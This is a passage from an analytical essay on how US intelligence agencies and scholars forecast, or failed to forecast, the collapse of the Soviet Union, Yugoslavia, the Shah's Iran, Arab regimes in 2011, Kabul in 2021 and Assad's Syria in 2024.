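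The agencies' specific predictions are easier to check. They thought a coup was the least likely form of military intervention, slightly less likely than independent action by local commanders and much less likely than martial law ordered by the government in Moscow, but a coup is what happened. They also listed the obstacles a coup would face: the difficulty of coordinating many units in secret, political divisions within the armed forces, officers' professional inhibitions, and the fear of mass resistance. The list is a decent account of why the coup failed. They said no republic was likely to be officially independent within a year, but Moscow recognised the independence of the three Baltic states after ten months. They thought Gorbachev would probably still be in office a year later, and he was, though he resigned about a month after that. The largest gap is that no scenario had the republics'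 leaders dissolving the country by agreement. The union broke up only in the anarchy scenario, in which the agencies expected civil wars and mass migrations to follow.

On 25 April 1991 the Office of Soviet Analysis sent the White House a memorandum called "The Soviet Cauldron". "The Soviet Cauldron" gave Boris Yeltsin a good chance of becoming the first popularly elected leader in Russian history, and he won the Russian presidency seven weeks later. It also set out evidence that hardliners were preparing to use force. The KGB chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, had argued that the army was sometimes needed to restore order at home. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, had reportedly ordered Soviet forces in Germany to form especially reliable units. On 28 March some 50,000 troops had moved smoothly into Moscow, which suggested that a command structure for such an operation was already in place. Kryuchkov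 and Yazov were among the ringleaders of the August coup attempt. The memorandum predicted that any attempt would start in Moscow with the arrest or murder of Yeltsin and other democrats and, according to Fischer, that it would probably fail. It gave no date or probability for an attempt, but it arrived four months ahead, early enough for a government to consider whom it would recognise.

Another CIA paper predicted in May that power would shift decisively to the republics within a year unless traditionalists blocked it with a coup.

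In July 1991 the agencies agreed on a five-year estimate, which they opened by writing that the Soviet Union was in a revolution that would probably sweep the Communist Party from power within that period. The party fell in less than six months. The agencies again described four scenarios, this time without odds, and listed indicators that would show each was under way. They wrote that the hardline scenario could unravel quickly if Yeltsin managed to "escape the center's dragnet and rally popular resistance", or if the army proved unreliable. Both happened a month later. But the agencies also thought that a failed crackdown would probably end in civil wars.

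This is Berkowitz's method of gates, and August 1991 shows how it works. To seize power, the hardliners who wanted to save the union needed a motive, forces and a reason not to wait. The April memorandum covered the first two. The third appeared when Gorbachev and the leaders of several republics set 20 August for signing a new union treaty, which would move power to the republics. Stopping that transfer would be much harder after the signing. The CIA pointed out that the date set a kind of deadline for the hardliners, and on 17 August the President's Daily Brief reported that they were preparing to seize power. By Gates's account, the brief warned of a strong chance that they would act within days, and they did so the next day.

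The brief's timing was almost exactly right, but it also mentioned a growing danger of "large-scale violence", and the coup collapsed within three days with few deaths. Gates and Bush described the brief in memoirs written years later, and Gates had spent a career at the CIA, so their accounts call for some caution.

The deadline made this warning better than earlier ones. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had resigned in December 1990, warning of a coming dictatorship. The Baltic killings followed in January and the troop movement in March, and in July there were rumours of a coup, which Gorbachev dismissed. An official who had treated each of these as the start of the final crisis would have been wrong several times before August. Gates can show that an event has become possible, and sometimes that it must happen soon if it happens at all, but they can't show that it will happen.

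The agencies' forecasts got worse again after the coup failed. In September 1991 they declared the Soviet system dead but did not foresee that the country would split into fifteen three months later. In November they predicted the worst civil disorder since the Bolsheviks consolidated power, which did not happen. Fischer concludes that they often anticipated an event but misjudged how long it would take, and that they gave too much weight to the economy and too little to nationalism. They also repeatedly expected more bloodshed than there was. Some events, such as Soviet consent to a united Germany within NATO, happened so fast that no estimate covered them beforehand.

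### Did the CIA fail?

In 1991 Turner made two claims that can be checked against the documents. One was that as director he never heard a suggestion that many Soviets recognised a growing, systemic economic problem. This is hard to reconcile with his own testimony. MacEachin notes that in each of those four annual hearings the CIA told Congress that the Soviet leadership had recognised the problems.

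Turner's other claim, that the bureaucracy had filtered out the ideas of any analysts who were more prescient before they reached the president, holds up better. MacEachin unintentionally gives an example. In April 1986 the CIA's Soviet office tried to dissent from an estimate of future Soviet nuclear forces. The office had calculated that even the lower projection would require spending on strategic weapons to rise by 11% a year, which would rule out the industrial modernisation at the centre of Gorbachev's programme. The estimate went out without the dissent. Helgerson's objection in 1989 did appear, but the agreed text was again the weaker forecast.

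Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the CIA's most persistent critic, relied on Turner. Berkowitz found him citing the passage at a confirmation hearing in 1991, in a government commission's report, in a book, in a television interview, in a farewell speech to the Senate and at a Harvard graduation in 2003. In 1995 it was the only evidence Moynihan offered for a bill to abolish the agency. Berkowitz found no occasion on which he quoted an actual intelligence paper. Because most of these papers were secret when the argument began, this omission is excusable only in his early speeches.

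MacEachin, who later wrote the defence of the CIA's record, also gave the most damaging testimony about it. In late 1988, while running the Office of Soviet Analysis, he told Congress that the CIA had "never really looked at the Soviet Union as a political entity" in which pressures might be building towards a transformation. He said that if such a study had existed, the government could never have published it. People would have been calling for his head, and he would not have published it himself. He added that anyone who had predicted a week earlier that Gorbachev would offer to cut half a million troops would have been called crazy.

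MacEachin was too hard on his staff about the troops. In June 1988 they had written that there was a good chance of a significant unilateral cut in defence spending. But his larger admission stands, and it is stronger evidence than anything he wrote in 1996, because in 1988 he did not know what would happen to the Soviet Union. His office had studied strikes, corruption, ethnic grievances and public cynicism throughout the decade, but it had not asked whether the whole political order could collapse. If the head of the relevant office would suppress such a study, the organisation cannot treat the absence of studies as evidence that the danger is small.

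Another dispute concerns the CIA's economic estimates. The agency put Soviet growth in the early 1980s at nearly 2% a year, but Berkowitz accepts that the true figure was close to zero. In 1989 the CIA wrote that the Soviet economy had at one time reached nearly 60% of the size of the American one, although its rouble and dollar estimates differed by more than 25 percentage points. Its *World Factbook* for 1987 put output per head $100 lower in West Germany than in East Germany, while another CIA handbook that year put it 32% higher, because two analysts had converted the currencies in different ways. The economist Anders Åslund argued that if the CIA's growth figures had been reasonably accurate, the Soviet Union would have had little need for reform.

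MacEachin replies that gross national product counts tanks and unsaleable shoes as output, so it can grow while people get poorer. He adds that the text around the numbers described an economy in terrible shape. Outside economists who reviewed the work for a House committee in 1991 largely agreed. They criticised the comparisons with the US economy, but found most of the reports up to 1988 "accurate, illuminating, and timely", and could not see how anyone had read them as describing a boom.

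Better growth figures might not have improved the forecast much. Fischer quotes a former Soviet economist who observed that poor economic performance is common, while the peacetime collapse of a political system is rare. Fischer also reports that most specialists now think Gorbachev's reforms wrecked the economy, rather than the economy wrecking the reforms.

Other defenders besides Berkowitz and MacEachin have ties to the CIA. Fischer was its historian, and it funded a Harvard case study that the defenders often cite. Richelson, a scholar at the private National Security Archive, is the exception. He used the Freedom of Information Act to get the documents released. His work with Berkowitz therefore deserves more weight, but the documents deserve the most. They show that the agency was right early about the economy and wrong in 1985 about political control. From September 1989, its analysts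 were ahead of the other agencies and most of the press. Calling the whole record a failure is too harsh, though Berkowitz's "generally good" fits the last two years much better than the mid-1980s. Berkowitz reserves the word "failure" for cases such as the CIA's 1978 judgement that Iran was not even in a pre-revolutionary state.

### The scholars who said it would fall

Most academic specialists did no better. Berkowitz writes that until the late 1970s, most Western scholars expected the Soviet Union to evolve rather than collapse. Most of the people who disagreed worked outside the field.

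Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, published *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in 1970. He expected the regime to fall between 1980 and 1985, when a long war with China would exhaust it and the non-Russian peoples would break away. He was right that the country would break up along national lines, but the war never came and the Soviet Union lasted until 1991. In a large study of domestic stresses in April 1986, CIA analysts quoted his remark that the regime had to change to stay in power but could preserve itself only by changing nothing. They concluded that the regime would contain its problems for the rest of the decade.

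Emmanuel Todd, a young French historian and demographer, predicted the collapse in *La Chute finale* (1976), partly because Soviet infant mortality had started to rise and the government had stopped publishing the figures. Todd thought it would take ten, twenty or thirty years. It took fifteen, but a forecast with so wide a range is easy to get right. Some demographers later attributed part of the rise in mortality to better registration of infant deaths in Central Asia, which made the rise weaker evidence than it had seemed. The government's decision to stop publishing the figures may have been a better warning sign.

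In work he presented in 1980 and published in *Weberian Sociological Theory* (1986), the American sociologist Randall Collins argued that an empire declines when its rivals have more people and wealth, when it has enemies on several sides, and when it must hold territory far from its core. All three conditions applied to the Soviet Union. Events partly support the theory, because the cost of military competition was one of the main reasons Gorbachev pursued reform. But Collins was thinking in decades, and his work gave a reader in 1986 no reason to expect the Soviet Union to collapse within five years.

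Bernard Levin, a columnist on *The Times* of London, came closest on timing. In 1977 he predicted that change would come from new men inside the Soviet leadership and, for the sake of neatness, suggested 14 July 1989, the bicentenary of the storming of the Bastille. The Berlin Wall fell four months later. Levin had good insight into where change would come from, but nobody could have reused his method of choosing the date.

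Seymour Martin Lipset and György Bence reviewed such predictions in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism* (1994). They asked why politicians and journalists, among them Ronald Reagan, Levin and Moynihan, had been right when so many specialists were wrong, and gave a partly political explanation. Those who foresaw the failure came from anti-communist backgrounds, on the right or the left, that disposed them to believe the worst of the Soviet system. Most academic specialists were left-liberals who were reluctant to think that planning could not work and spent their time explaining how the system functioned.

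This may well explain why the specialists missed the collapse, but it gives little reason to trust the others. Someone disposed to believe the worst of a regime will predict its fall in good years and bad. Suppose a critic had announced in 1921, and every ten years after that, that Soviet rule would end within ten years. The critic would have been wrong six times before being right in 1981. Lipset and Bence collected predictions of a collapse that had happened, so failed predictions of other collapses were outside their subject, and nobody seems to have counted them. Examples are easy to find. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), Gordon Chang gave the Communist government about ten years at most. Todd, who had foreseen the Soviet collapse, published a book in 2002 on the breakdown of the American order. Without the number of failures, we cannot calculate the precision of the scholars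 who foresaw the Soviet collapse, so we have little basis for trusting the next prediction made by the same method.

Kuran's theory of hidden opinions implies that foreign scholars, whatever their politics, could see little of the private discontent that made the collapse possible.

### Yugoslavia: an accurate warning that changed nothing

In an unusually direct estimate issued on 18 October 1990, the US intelligence agencies predicted that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within one year and would probably dissolve within two. They also predicted that economic reform would not prevent this and that the breakup would be violent. No agency dissented. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence eight months later, and war began. By April 1992, eighteen months after the estimate, only Serbia and Montenegro remained in the federation.

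*Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015), a study by two RAND researchers for the CIA's research centre, suggests some reasons why US analysts knew Yugoslavia well. The United States had courted the country since its break with Moscow in 1948 (which US intelligence had failed to foresee), and decades of political and economic contact had produced good information. Analysts had written 34 estimates and similar papers on Yugoslavia. They had long thought that Tito, its ruler until 1980, was irreplaceable, and that the richer northern republics resented paying for the poorer south. They also knew that a 1969 law, meant to deter invasion, had given each republic its own territorial force alongside the national army, so each republic had trained troops that it could use against the others.

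In Yugoslavia, the institutions that would fight one another already existed and their leaders were quarrelling in public, whereas the Soviet coup depended on secrecy. This probably made it easier to forecast when Yugoslavia would break up, though one successful forecast is weak evidence for a general rule.

The analysts were less accurate about where the violence would occur. They gave most attention to Kosovo, where fighting seemed imminent, and expected a long armed uprising by its Albanian population, but war did not start there until 1998. They called Bosnia the greatest threat of violence but gave it only a paragraph, and the worst war broke out there in 1992. They also thought a full-scale war between republics was unlikely, a view that soon became hard to defend as Serbia and Croatia fought.

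It did not prepare. Treverton and Miles interviewed the officials who received the estimate and give four reasons why policy stayed the same.

The drafters had little contact with the policymakers they were writing for, who were busy with the recent fall of communist governments across Eastern Europe, trouble in the Soviet Union, and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August. Robert Hutchings, who handled European affairs on the National Security Council, thought the estimate would have been better if its drafters had asked officials what they were thinking. Intelligence professionals have long disagreed about how closely analysts should work with policymakers. One school, associated with Gates, wants them close so that their work is relevant, while another, associated with Sherman Kent, wants distance so that policymakers do not distort the analysis.

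Treverton and Miles suspect that expertise also made it harder for two senior officials to accept the news that Yugoslavia's arrangements had failed. The national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, and the deputy secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, both knew the country from earlier in their careers. They understood how its arrangements held hostile groups together and thought them a fine solution.

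Officials also read the estimate through Cold War ideas. For decades the United States had supported self-determination to argue for the freedom of Moscow's satellites. In Yugoslavia, the same principle favoured independence for Slovenia and Croatia, but it included no plan for the people who would become minorities in the new states. The Germans had just reunited their own country in the name of self-determination, so they could not credibly argue against it.

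Finally, the estimate did not include any actions that officials could take. James Dobbins of the State Department wanted it to identify pressure points, without which "you might as well send it straight to the outbox". Another official already knew that the country was in danger and needed a course of action that would not have horrible consequences. Under the cost-loss rule, too, a more accurate probability has no value to officials who have no precaution they are willing to take.

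The Soviet warnings were vaguer about dates, but officials still used them. Doubts about Gorbachev's survival persuaded the Bush administration to hurry to settle arms treaties and German unification while someone in Moscow could still sign. Secretary of State James Baker compared the situation to a falling stock market in which it was time to sell. Washington wanted these agreements anyway, so it had little to lose by acting on a doubtful warning. Bush did not act on the warning when he had more to lose, as he would have by dropping Gorbachev for Yeltsin. During the coup, he wrote in his diary that events vindicated staying with Gorbachev, since an earlier switch would have brought a far worse military crackdown. Berkowitz takes this as evidence that the administration's surprise came from its policy and not from its intelligence.

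Marten van Heuven, the intelligence officer who commissioned the Yugoslav estimate, thinks it is unfair to complain that it lacked policy options, because judging policy was not its purpose. He also thinks that adding options would probably have destroyed the agencies' agreement. Their unanimity was much of what made the estimate so striking, and if every agency had also had to agree on what to do about Serbia, the forecast would probably have been less informative. One policymaker had a more workable idea, which was to first establish that the country was going to fall apart and then set out ways of managing the breakup in a second paper. Different people could have written that paper, and it could have included dissents without weakening the first. It is less certain that anyone would have acted on it. The officials who say they lacked options were speaking many years later, after a war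 that killed about 100,000 people in Bosnia, and one of them recalled the cabinet's attitude at the time as "we don't want any of this right now".

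## Iran, the Arab uprisings, Kabul and Damascus: regimes that fell by surprise

Even Berkowitz, who defends the CIA's Soviet work, calls its work on Iran a failure. In August 1978 the agency published a paper stating that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". The Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, fled in January 1979, and his government fell within a month.

On 11 November 1978, President Jimmy Carter wrote to his senior advisers that he was dissatisfied with the intelligence and ordered a review, as *Policy Perception and Misperception* recounts. The best account of what went wrong is the CIA's own post-mortem, *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979). Most of it was the work of Robert Jervis, a political scientist who was then a consultant to the agency, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a private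 research group.

The famous sentence had little research behind it. It came from the preface to *Iran After the Shah*, a study of how an orderly succession might work. Analysts had finished the study in early summer, and apparently nobody asked whether it should still go out in late August, after months of riots. From the summer of 1977 to November 1978, the CIA produced no paper whose main subject was whether the regime could be overthrown. Ten years later, MacEachin admitted to much the same gap on the Soviet Union.

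### Two beliefs that the news could not shake

Nearly everyone in the US government thought that the Shah was strong and his opponents weak and divided. Devlin and Jervis found that this view rested on the more specific beliefs that the Shah would use force if matters became serious and that the opposition would split. Officials expected moderate clerics to make a deal, isolating Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled leader of the religious opposition.

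Both beliefs were reasonable, but almost nothing short of the regime's final crisis could count against them. If the Shah held back today, he might still crack down tomorrow. Analysts also took comfort in his restraint, because they assumed he would have acted if the danger were real. The unrest could therefore grow very large without making them reconsider. The two beliefs were also in tension, since repression would probably unite the opposition, while waiting for it to split would make repression harder.

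Officials had evidence that bore on the first belief. In December 1977 the US embassy in Tehran had no doubt that the authorities would restore order by force if student protests continued. Much bigger protests followed, and officials kept making the same prediction about each new level of disorder. After riots in the city of Tabriz in February 1978, the embassy found the government's mild response surprising and rather encouraging. The response contradicted the prediction, but officials took it as good news because they were worried that the Shah would overreact. The United States was also urging him to use as little force as possible. In September his generals had to persuade him to impose martial law. Troops then killed many demonstrators in Tehran, but he soon went back to making concessions.

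The second belief depended on whether the moderates could risk a deal that Khomeini would denounce, and several field reports indicated that they could not. Ayatollah Shariat-Madari, the leading moderate, felt unable to differ much from Khomeini in public, and in May he denied having met government representatives. In mid-August the embassy suggested that the moderates might be satisfied with a new prime minister, some changes in the cabinet and a serious campaign against corruption. Within weeks a new prime minister had conceded far more, and they were still not satisfied. Nobody seems to have gone back to the August cable and noticed that it had been wrong.

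One reason nobody looked harder was that American officials hardly spoke to Iranians outside the elite. They considered contact with the opposition too risky for relations with the Shah. No one interviewed an ordinary protester, and the CIA did not know what Khomeini was saying on the cassettes circulating in Iran. The word "hate" appeared in the official documents only in a report that Shariat-Madari hated Khomeini, though millions of Iranians evidently hated the Shah. The lack of information also perpetuated itself. Iran looked stable, so its domestic politics had a low priority, and as a result little information arrived that might have made the country look less stable.

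The CIA's daily routine also discouraged analysts from asking the question. They gained most from writing short items on the latest events for the *National Intelligence Daily*, and a belief about what the Shah would do in an emergency seldom affected those items. Few people worked on Iran, colleagues usually deferred to the senior political analyst, and there was no real peer review. The opposition also grew slowly, so analysts who read every cable got used to the riots. Devlin and Jervis imagine that an analyst who fell into a coma in the autumn of 1977 and woke the following summer would have been amazed.

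Government publications did report the trouble in Iran. The *Morning Summary*, a government bulletin, reported on 29 January 1978 that the Shah's Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963, according to the notes to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence*. By May the CIA's daily was warning that there was little room for compromise. Readers learned that Iran was restless, but not that the regime might fall. Turner, the CIA's director at the time, later conceded, in a remark quoted by Takeyh, that the agency had not forecast that an elderly cleric would unite the opposition in a national revolution.

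In September 1978, analysts were asked for a paper on the Shah's short-term prospects. Deciding to write it took a week and drafting it took ten more days, by which time the streets were quieter. The paper concluded that the Shah no longer seemed in immediate danger but was unlikely to last another 18 to 24 months. Most analysts changed their minds between mid-October and early November, when oil workers went on strike, a form of protest that soldiers couldn't end by dispersing a crowd.

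Devlin and Jervis think better methods might have brought the alarm forward from November, but probably not much before September. They mainly proposed that analysts write down what should not happen if their beliefs were right, such as a march above a certain size without a crackdown. This would have made the failed predictions of February and August harder to ignore, though it would not have forecast the revolution.

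Devlin and Jervis also hesitate to reward the people who were right. Those who took the unrest seriously had generally thought the Shah weak for years, and had probably forecast his fall too early. The intelligence agencies had written in the late 1950s and early 1960s that he probably could not survive. Those false alarms made later analysts slower to believe he was in danger when he was. They therefore wanted the CIA to study its false alarms and successes as well as its failures, for much the same reason that Goldstone and colleagues used matched controls.

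The analysts were right on one important point: the armed forces were loyal, and wavered only very late, when the Shah seemed about to give up. Devlin and Jervis could think of no other recent case in which a mass uprising had beaten an entrenched regime with large and united security forces. The outcome also depended on whether the Shah would order the army to fight, so judging the army's loyalty correctly was not enough to forecast it.

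### What Washington knew before the Arab uprisings

In one respect, the US government was better prepared for the Arab uprisings than for Iran's revolution, because it had studied the risk of unrest beforehand. FAS's *Presidential Directives* lists a study of political reform in the Middle East and North Africa that President Barack Obama ordered on 12 August 2010. Officials met weekly for several months. Fox News' *Obama Ordered Secret Report on Political Unrest in Egypt Last Summer* describes an 18-page classified report that named Egypt among the likely flashpoints.

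The report gave no date. On 17 December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire, and four weeks later President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled. Large protests began in Egypt on 25 January 2011, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

Between those two dates, senators questioned Stephanie O'Sullivan, a CIA official whom Obama had nominated as deputy head of US intelligence. In the hearing, published as *Nomination of Stephanie O'Sullivan to Be Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2011), Senator Ron Wyden asked when the intelligence agencies had first told the president that protesters might threaten Mubarak's hold on power. O'Sullivan answered that the agencies had long considered the region's political stagnation untenable and had warned of instability, but had not known what would trigger it.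 She did not give a date, even when Wyden asked again.

James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, defended the agencies two weeks later, in the committee's *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States* (2012). He said they had tracked the causes of unrest but were not clairvoyant. He was convinced that Ben Ali had left for work on his last day in power without planning to flee. If so, even a spy in his office could not have reported the decision that morning. Clapper also admitted that Tunisia was probably not among the ten countries the agencies watched most closely, according to Democracy Now!'s *Report Ordered by Obama Warned of Mideast Unrest*.

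This defence works better for Tunisia than for Egypt. Eleven days passed between Ben Ali's flight and the first big protest in Cairo, and the organisers had announced the date on Facebook. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said she had found the pages easily without being a member, and thought most of the warnings in that interval had come from the military's regional command rather than the intelligence agencies. Clapper replied that online activity does not reveal the time and circumstances of an event. In this case it did reveal the time, but nobody knew how many people would come or what the army would do.

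Israel had strong reason to watch Egypt closely. On the day the protests began, its head of military intelligence, Aviv Kohavi, told a parliamentary committee that Mubarak faced no significant threat. According to The Jerusalem Post's *MI chief tells Knesset no real threat to Mubarak's regime*, Kohavi argued that the opposition was not united and that the Muslim Brotherhood, the largest Islamist movement, could not take power. He may have been right about both, but Mubarak fell 17 days later. As in Iran, a weak organised opposition was poor evidence that the ruler was secure.

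### What the specialists had underrated

Scholars of the Arab world did no better. The political scientist F. Gregory Gause had argued in 2005 that Washington's authoritarian allies would remain stable. Gause (2011), in *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring*, called that judgement "spectacularly wrong" and named three things he and his colleagues had underrated.

The first was that armies might abandon their rulers. Many Arab presidents were former officers, and armies had helped them put down earlier revolts, so specialists came to assume the armies would stay loyal. They had studied the military closely during the coups of the 1950s and 1960s but lost interest when the coups stopped.

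The second was economic reform. Egypt and Tunisia had privatised state companies, attracted foreign investment and earned praise from the International Monetary Fund as late as 2010. Some scholars expected these reforms to create a grateful business class. Some families did become very rich, including relatives of the presidents, but they did not help the regimes in the crisis and made the public angrier. The middle class did not support the regimes either. Wael Ghonim, a Google executive who should have done well in Mubarak's Egypt, ran one of the Facebook pages that helped organise the revolt. A forecaster who counted growth and reform as signs of stability would have ranked the two countries as safer than they were.

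The third was the feeling of belonging to one Arab world, which most specialists thought had faded since the defeat by Israel in 1967. Arabs had watched Iran's protests in 2009 without copying them, but protests spread across the region within weeks of Tunisia's uprising. Forecasting models often treat each country as a separate case, but one ruler's fall can change what people in the next country think is possible.

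Marc Lynch disputes part of this admission. In Good Authority's *Explaining the Arab uprisings* (2014), he points out that scholars had written extensively about protest, Islamist parties and Arab media, and that nobody who studied Egypt in the 2000s could have missed the strikes. He thinks they erred by overrating the regimes' ability to withstand the pressure. Many had written in the 1990s about transitions to democracy that never happened, and had learned from that error to expect dictators to last.

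Lynch seems more convincing than Gause on protest, and Gause may judge the field too harshly even on armies. Eva Bellin's *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2004) had already argued that the region's regimes survived because their security forces were able and willing to repress. Bellin added that forces organised around family and sect would be the least willing to give up power. Gause offered a similar explanation seven years later, but few people had used the theory to ask which armies would refuse to shoot.

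*From Resilience to Revolt* (Aarts, van Dijke and colleagues, 2012), a review for the Dutch justice ministry, collects other explanations. Nassim Taleb and Mark Blyth, for example, argue that suppressing small disturbances lets pressure build until the whole system breaks, and that analysts waste their time looking for the trigger. That may be true, but it applies to Saudi Arabia as much as to Tunisia, so it cannot be used to predict which will break. As an example of hindsight, the review cites the journalist Rami Khouri, who asked in a 2009 article why Arabs do not revolt and two years later called a democratic Middle East inevitable.

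### Which armies stayed loyal

Protest spread widely in 2011, but only some rulers fell. Gause explains this first by who the officers were. In Tunisia and Egypt, which are mostly Sunni Muslim, the armies were fairly professional and were not the ruler's personal force. Their commanders could expect to have influence under the next government. In Bahrain, a Sunni monarchy rules a Shia majority through Sunni-led forces, whose commanders would probably lose their posts, or worse, if the majority took over. Similarly, many officers in Syria came from the same Alawite minority as the ruling Assad family.

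Brownlee, Masoud and Reynolds (2013), in *Why the Modest Harvest of the Arab Spring?*, object that the army's behaviour is too close to the outcome to explain it. They point instead to two conditions that were visible years earlier, oil wealth and inherited power. Oil pays for soldiers and handouts, and a past transfer of power from father to son shows that the security forces accept family rule. They expect a ruler with either one to survive and a ruler with neither to fall quickly.

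| Country | The forces in 2011 | Oil wealth or inherited rule? | What happened to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Sided with the protesters | Neither | Fled in January 2011 |
| Egypt | Sided with the protesters | Neither | Resigned in February 2011 |
| Yemen | Split; units led by the ruler's family stayed loyal | Neither | Left office in 2012 |
| Libya | Split; units led by the ruler's family stayed loyal | Oil | Killed in October 2011, after NATO intervened |
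| Bahrain | Stayed loyal | Inherited rule | Survived |
| Syria | Mostly stayed loyal | Inherited rule | Survived until December 2024 |

The fit is good, and Brownlee and colleagues take it as support for the older theories of durable autocracy. They attribute the one exception, Libya, to the foreign air campaign. But they built the rule after seeing these six results, so it was almost bound to match them. Later cases are a fairer test. The rule correctly predicts the fall of Sudan's Omar al-Bashir, who had not inherited power and had lost most of the country's oil when the south seceded. His generals removed him in April 2019. That same month Algeria's army chief forced out President Abdelaziz Bouteflika after six weeks of protest, despite the country's oil and gas. The generals stayed in charge there, so Algeria counts against the rule only if the rule is about rulers rather than regimes.

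Forecasters can observe conditions like these before a crisis and use them to judge which rulers are likely to have loyal forces when it starts, but not how long that loyalty will last. In two later cases, it ended within days.

### Kabul, August 2021

Afghanistan's government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, many times the usual estimates of Taliban strength. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw its troops, and in April 2021 President Joe Biden announced that they would all leave by September. According to reports in American newspapers and by Reuters, US officials' estimates of how long the Afghan government would last grew shorter over the summer.

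| Date | Estimate | Time Kabul actually had left |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | The Taliban could control most of the country within two to three years of a withdrawal without a peace deal | Less than five months |
| Late June | The government could fall as soon as six months after the withdrawal | Less than two months |
| About 10 August | Kabul could be cut off within 30 days and fall within 90 | Five days |

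Each revision moved the estimates in the right direction, but too slowly to keep up with events. None of the estimates was strictly false, because each described what "could" happen. They also rested on the questionable assumption that the collapse would begin only after the Americans had gone. Afghan soldiers had been deciding what to do since the 2020 agreement, and Kabul fell on 15 August, before the last US troops had left.

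Other warnings were better. On 13 July, 23 diplomats at the US embassy signed a dissent cable predicting rapid Taliban gains and a collapse soon after the withdrawal deadline. The *New York Times* later reported on a July intelligence assessment that a cascading collapse could quickly follow if the Taliban took cities. That condition was a gate in Berkowitz's sense. The first provincial capital, Zaranj, fell on 6 August, and Kabul fell nine days later. The conditional warning was more useful than any estimate of how many months the government would last, but only for about a week. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, said afterwards that a rapid collapse had been among the scenarios, but that he had seen nothing to indicate one in 11 days.

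According to official reviews, the army's will to fight had been failing for much longer. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the US government's Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, gives most weight to the American decision to leave. The 2020 agreement persuaded many soldiers that Washington was handing the country to the Taliban. The inspector general counted 7,423 US air strikes in 2019 and 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the agreement took effect. The contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft also left. President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders, and units ran short of food, ammunition and pay.

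Meanwhile the Taliban were negotiating surrenders, starting in villages early in 2020, according to the *Washington Post*. Afghan officials often described the deals as ceasefires, but the Taliban were paying government troops to hand over their weapons. Over the next year and a half the talks moved up to districts and then to provincial capitals, and Jalalabad, the last big city the government held outside Kabul, surrendered without a fight. Each surrender gave the remaining soldiers less reason to fight, in a threshold cascade. In September 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told the Senate that the Pentagon had not anticipated the snowball effect of these deals or grasped the damage that Ghani's reshuffles had done.

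The deals took place over 18 months and involved thousands of people, so they were hardly secret. But the United States had become less able to see what was happening within Afghan forces. It had withdrawn most of its advisers from Afghan fighting units years earlier, and Milley told the Senate that nobody can measure morale from a distance. In 2019 the military command also stopped assessing how many districts the government controlled, because it thought the figures were of little use to commanders. The last published count, from October 2018, put about 54% of districts under government control or influence. The Americans had therefore collected some of the relevant information in Afghanistan before they stopped, which they had never done in Iran.

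The State Department's after-action review, released in 2023, found that senior officials had not thought enough about worst cases or how quickly they might happen. Officials also had a reason to sound more hopeful than their intelligence warranted, because planning openly for the fall of Kabul could have shaken the confidence of the soldiers defending it. Their public statements were therefore a poor guide to what they knew.

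### Damascus, November and December 2024

By 2024 Bashar al-Assad had survived 13 years of civil war in Syria. The front lines had barely moved for four years, and most observers thought he had won. The Arab League had readmitted Syria in 2023, and Italy decided in July 2024 to send an ambassador back to Damascus. On 2 December, five days into the offensive that removed Assad, Reuters reported that American and Emirati officials had been discussing whether to ease sanctions if he distanced himself from Iran.

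The offensive began on 27 November, when rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham advanced from Idlib in the north-west. Within three days they had taken most of Aleppo, one of Syria's two largest cities. Assad ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, but troops took off their uniforms and went home. The rebels took Hama on 5 December and entered Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow.

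People who thought Assad was secure had mistaken his allies' strength for his army's. The last time the army had fought without Russian air power, in 2015, it lost Idlib, and Assad admitted in a speech that he was short of soldiers. Russia intervened that September, Iran and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah sent more fighters, and the army then won for several years. By late 2024 Russia was occupied in Ukraine, and Israel had killed much of Hezbollah's leadership. The army was about to fight largely on its own again, so its record in 2015 was a better guide to how it would perform than its record from 2016 to 2020. All this was public knowledge. The rebels' planned offensive was not, but Reuters later reported that they had told Turkey about it some six months in advance.

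Gause had treated Syria as the test of his explanation. He expected Assad to survive if minority officers stood by the regime, but thought they might bring it down if they came to see the army as the family's private tool. The officers stood by Assad for 13 years and he survived, but in the end they stopped fighting for him rather than overthrowing him. Brownlee and colleagues had predicted that hereditary regimes might eventually fall, but only violently, and that they would not send the ruler into exile. They were right about the violence, since the war killed hundreds of thousands of people. But the final 11 days, which ended with Assad in exile, looked more like Tunisia's uprising than their theory allowed. They had explained the Libyan regime's fall by foreign intervention. Foreign intervention probably also explains why the Syrian regime lasted, so inherited rule explains less of its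 survival.

### Dhaka, August 2024

Several other governments have fallen to protests since 2024. In Nepal, the police killed 19 demonstrators on 8 September 2025, and the prime minister resigned the next day. In Madagascar, an army unit that had helped bring the president to power in 2009 joined the protesters in October 2025, and he fled within days. Bangladesh is the best-documented case because the United Nations human rights office investigated it at the new government's invitation. The office's February 2025 report drew on more than 230 interviews with victims and witnesses and 36 with officials, including senior figures from the security forces.

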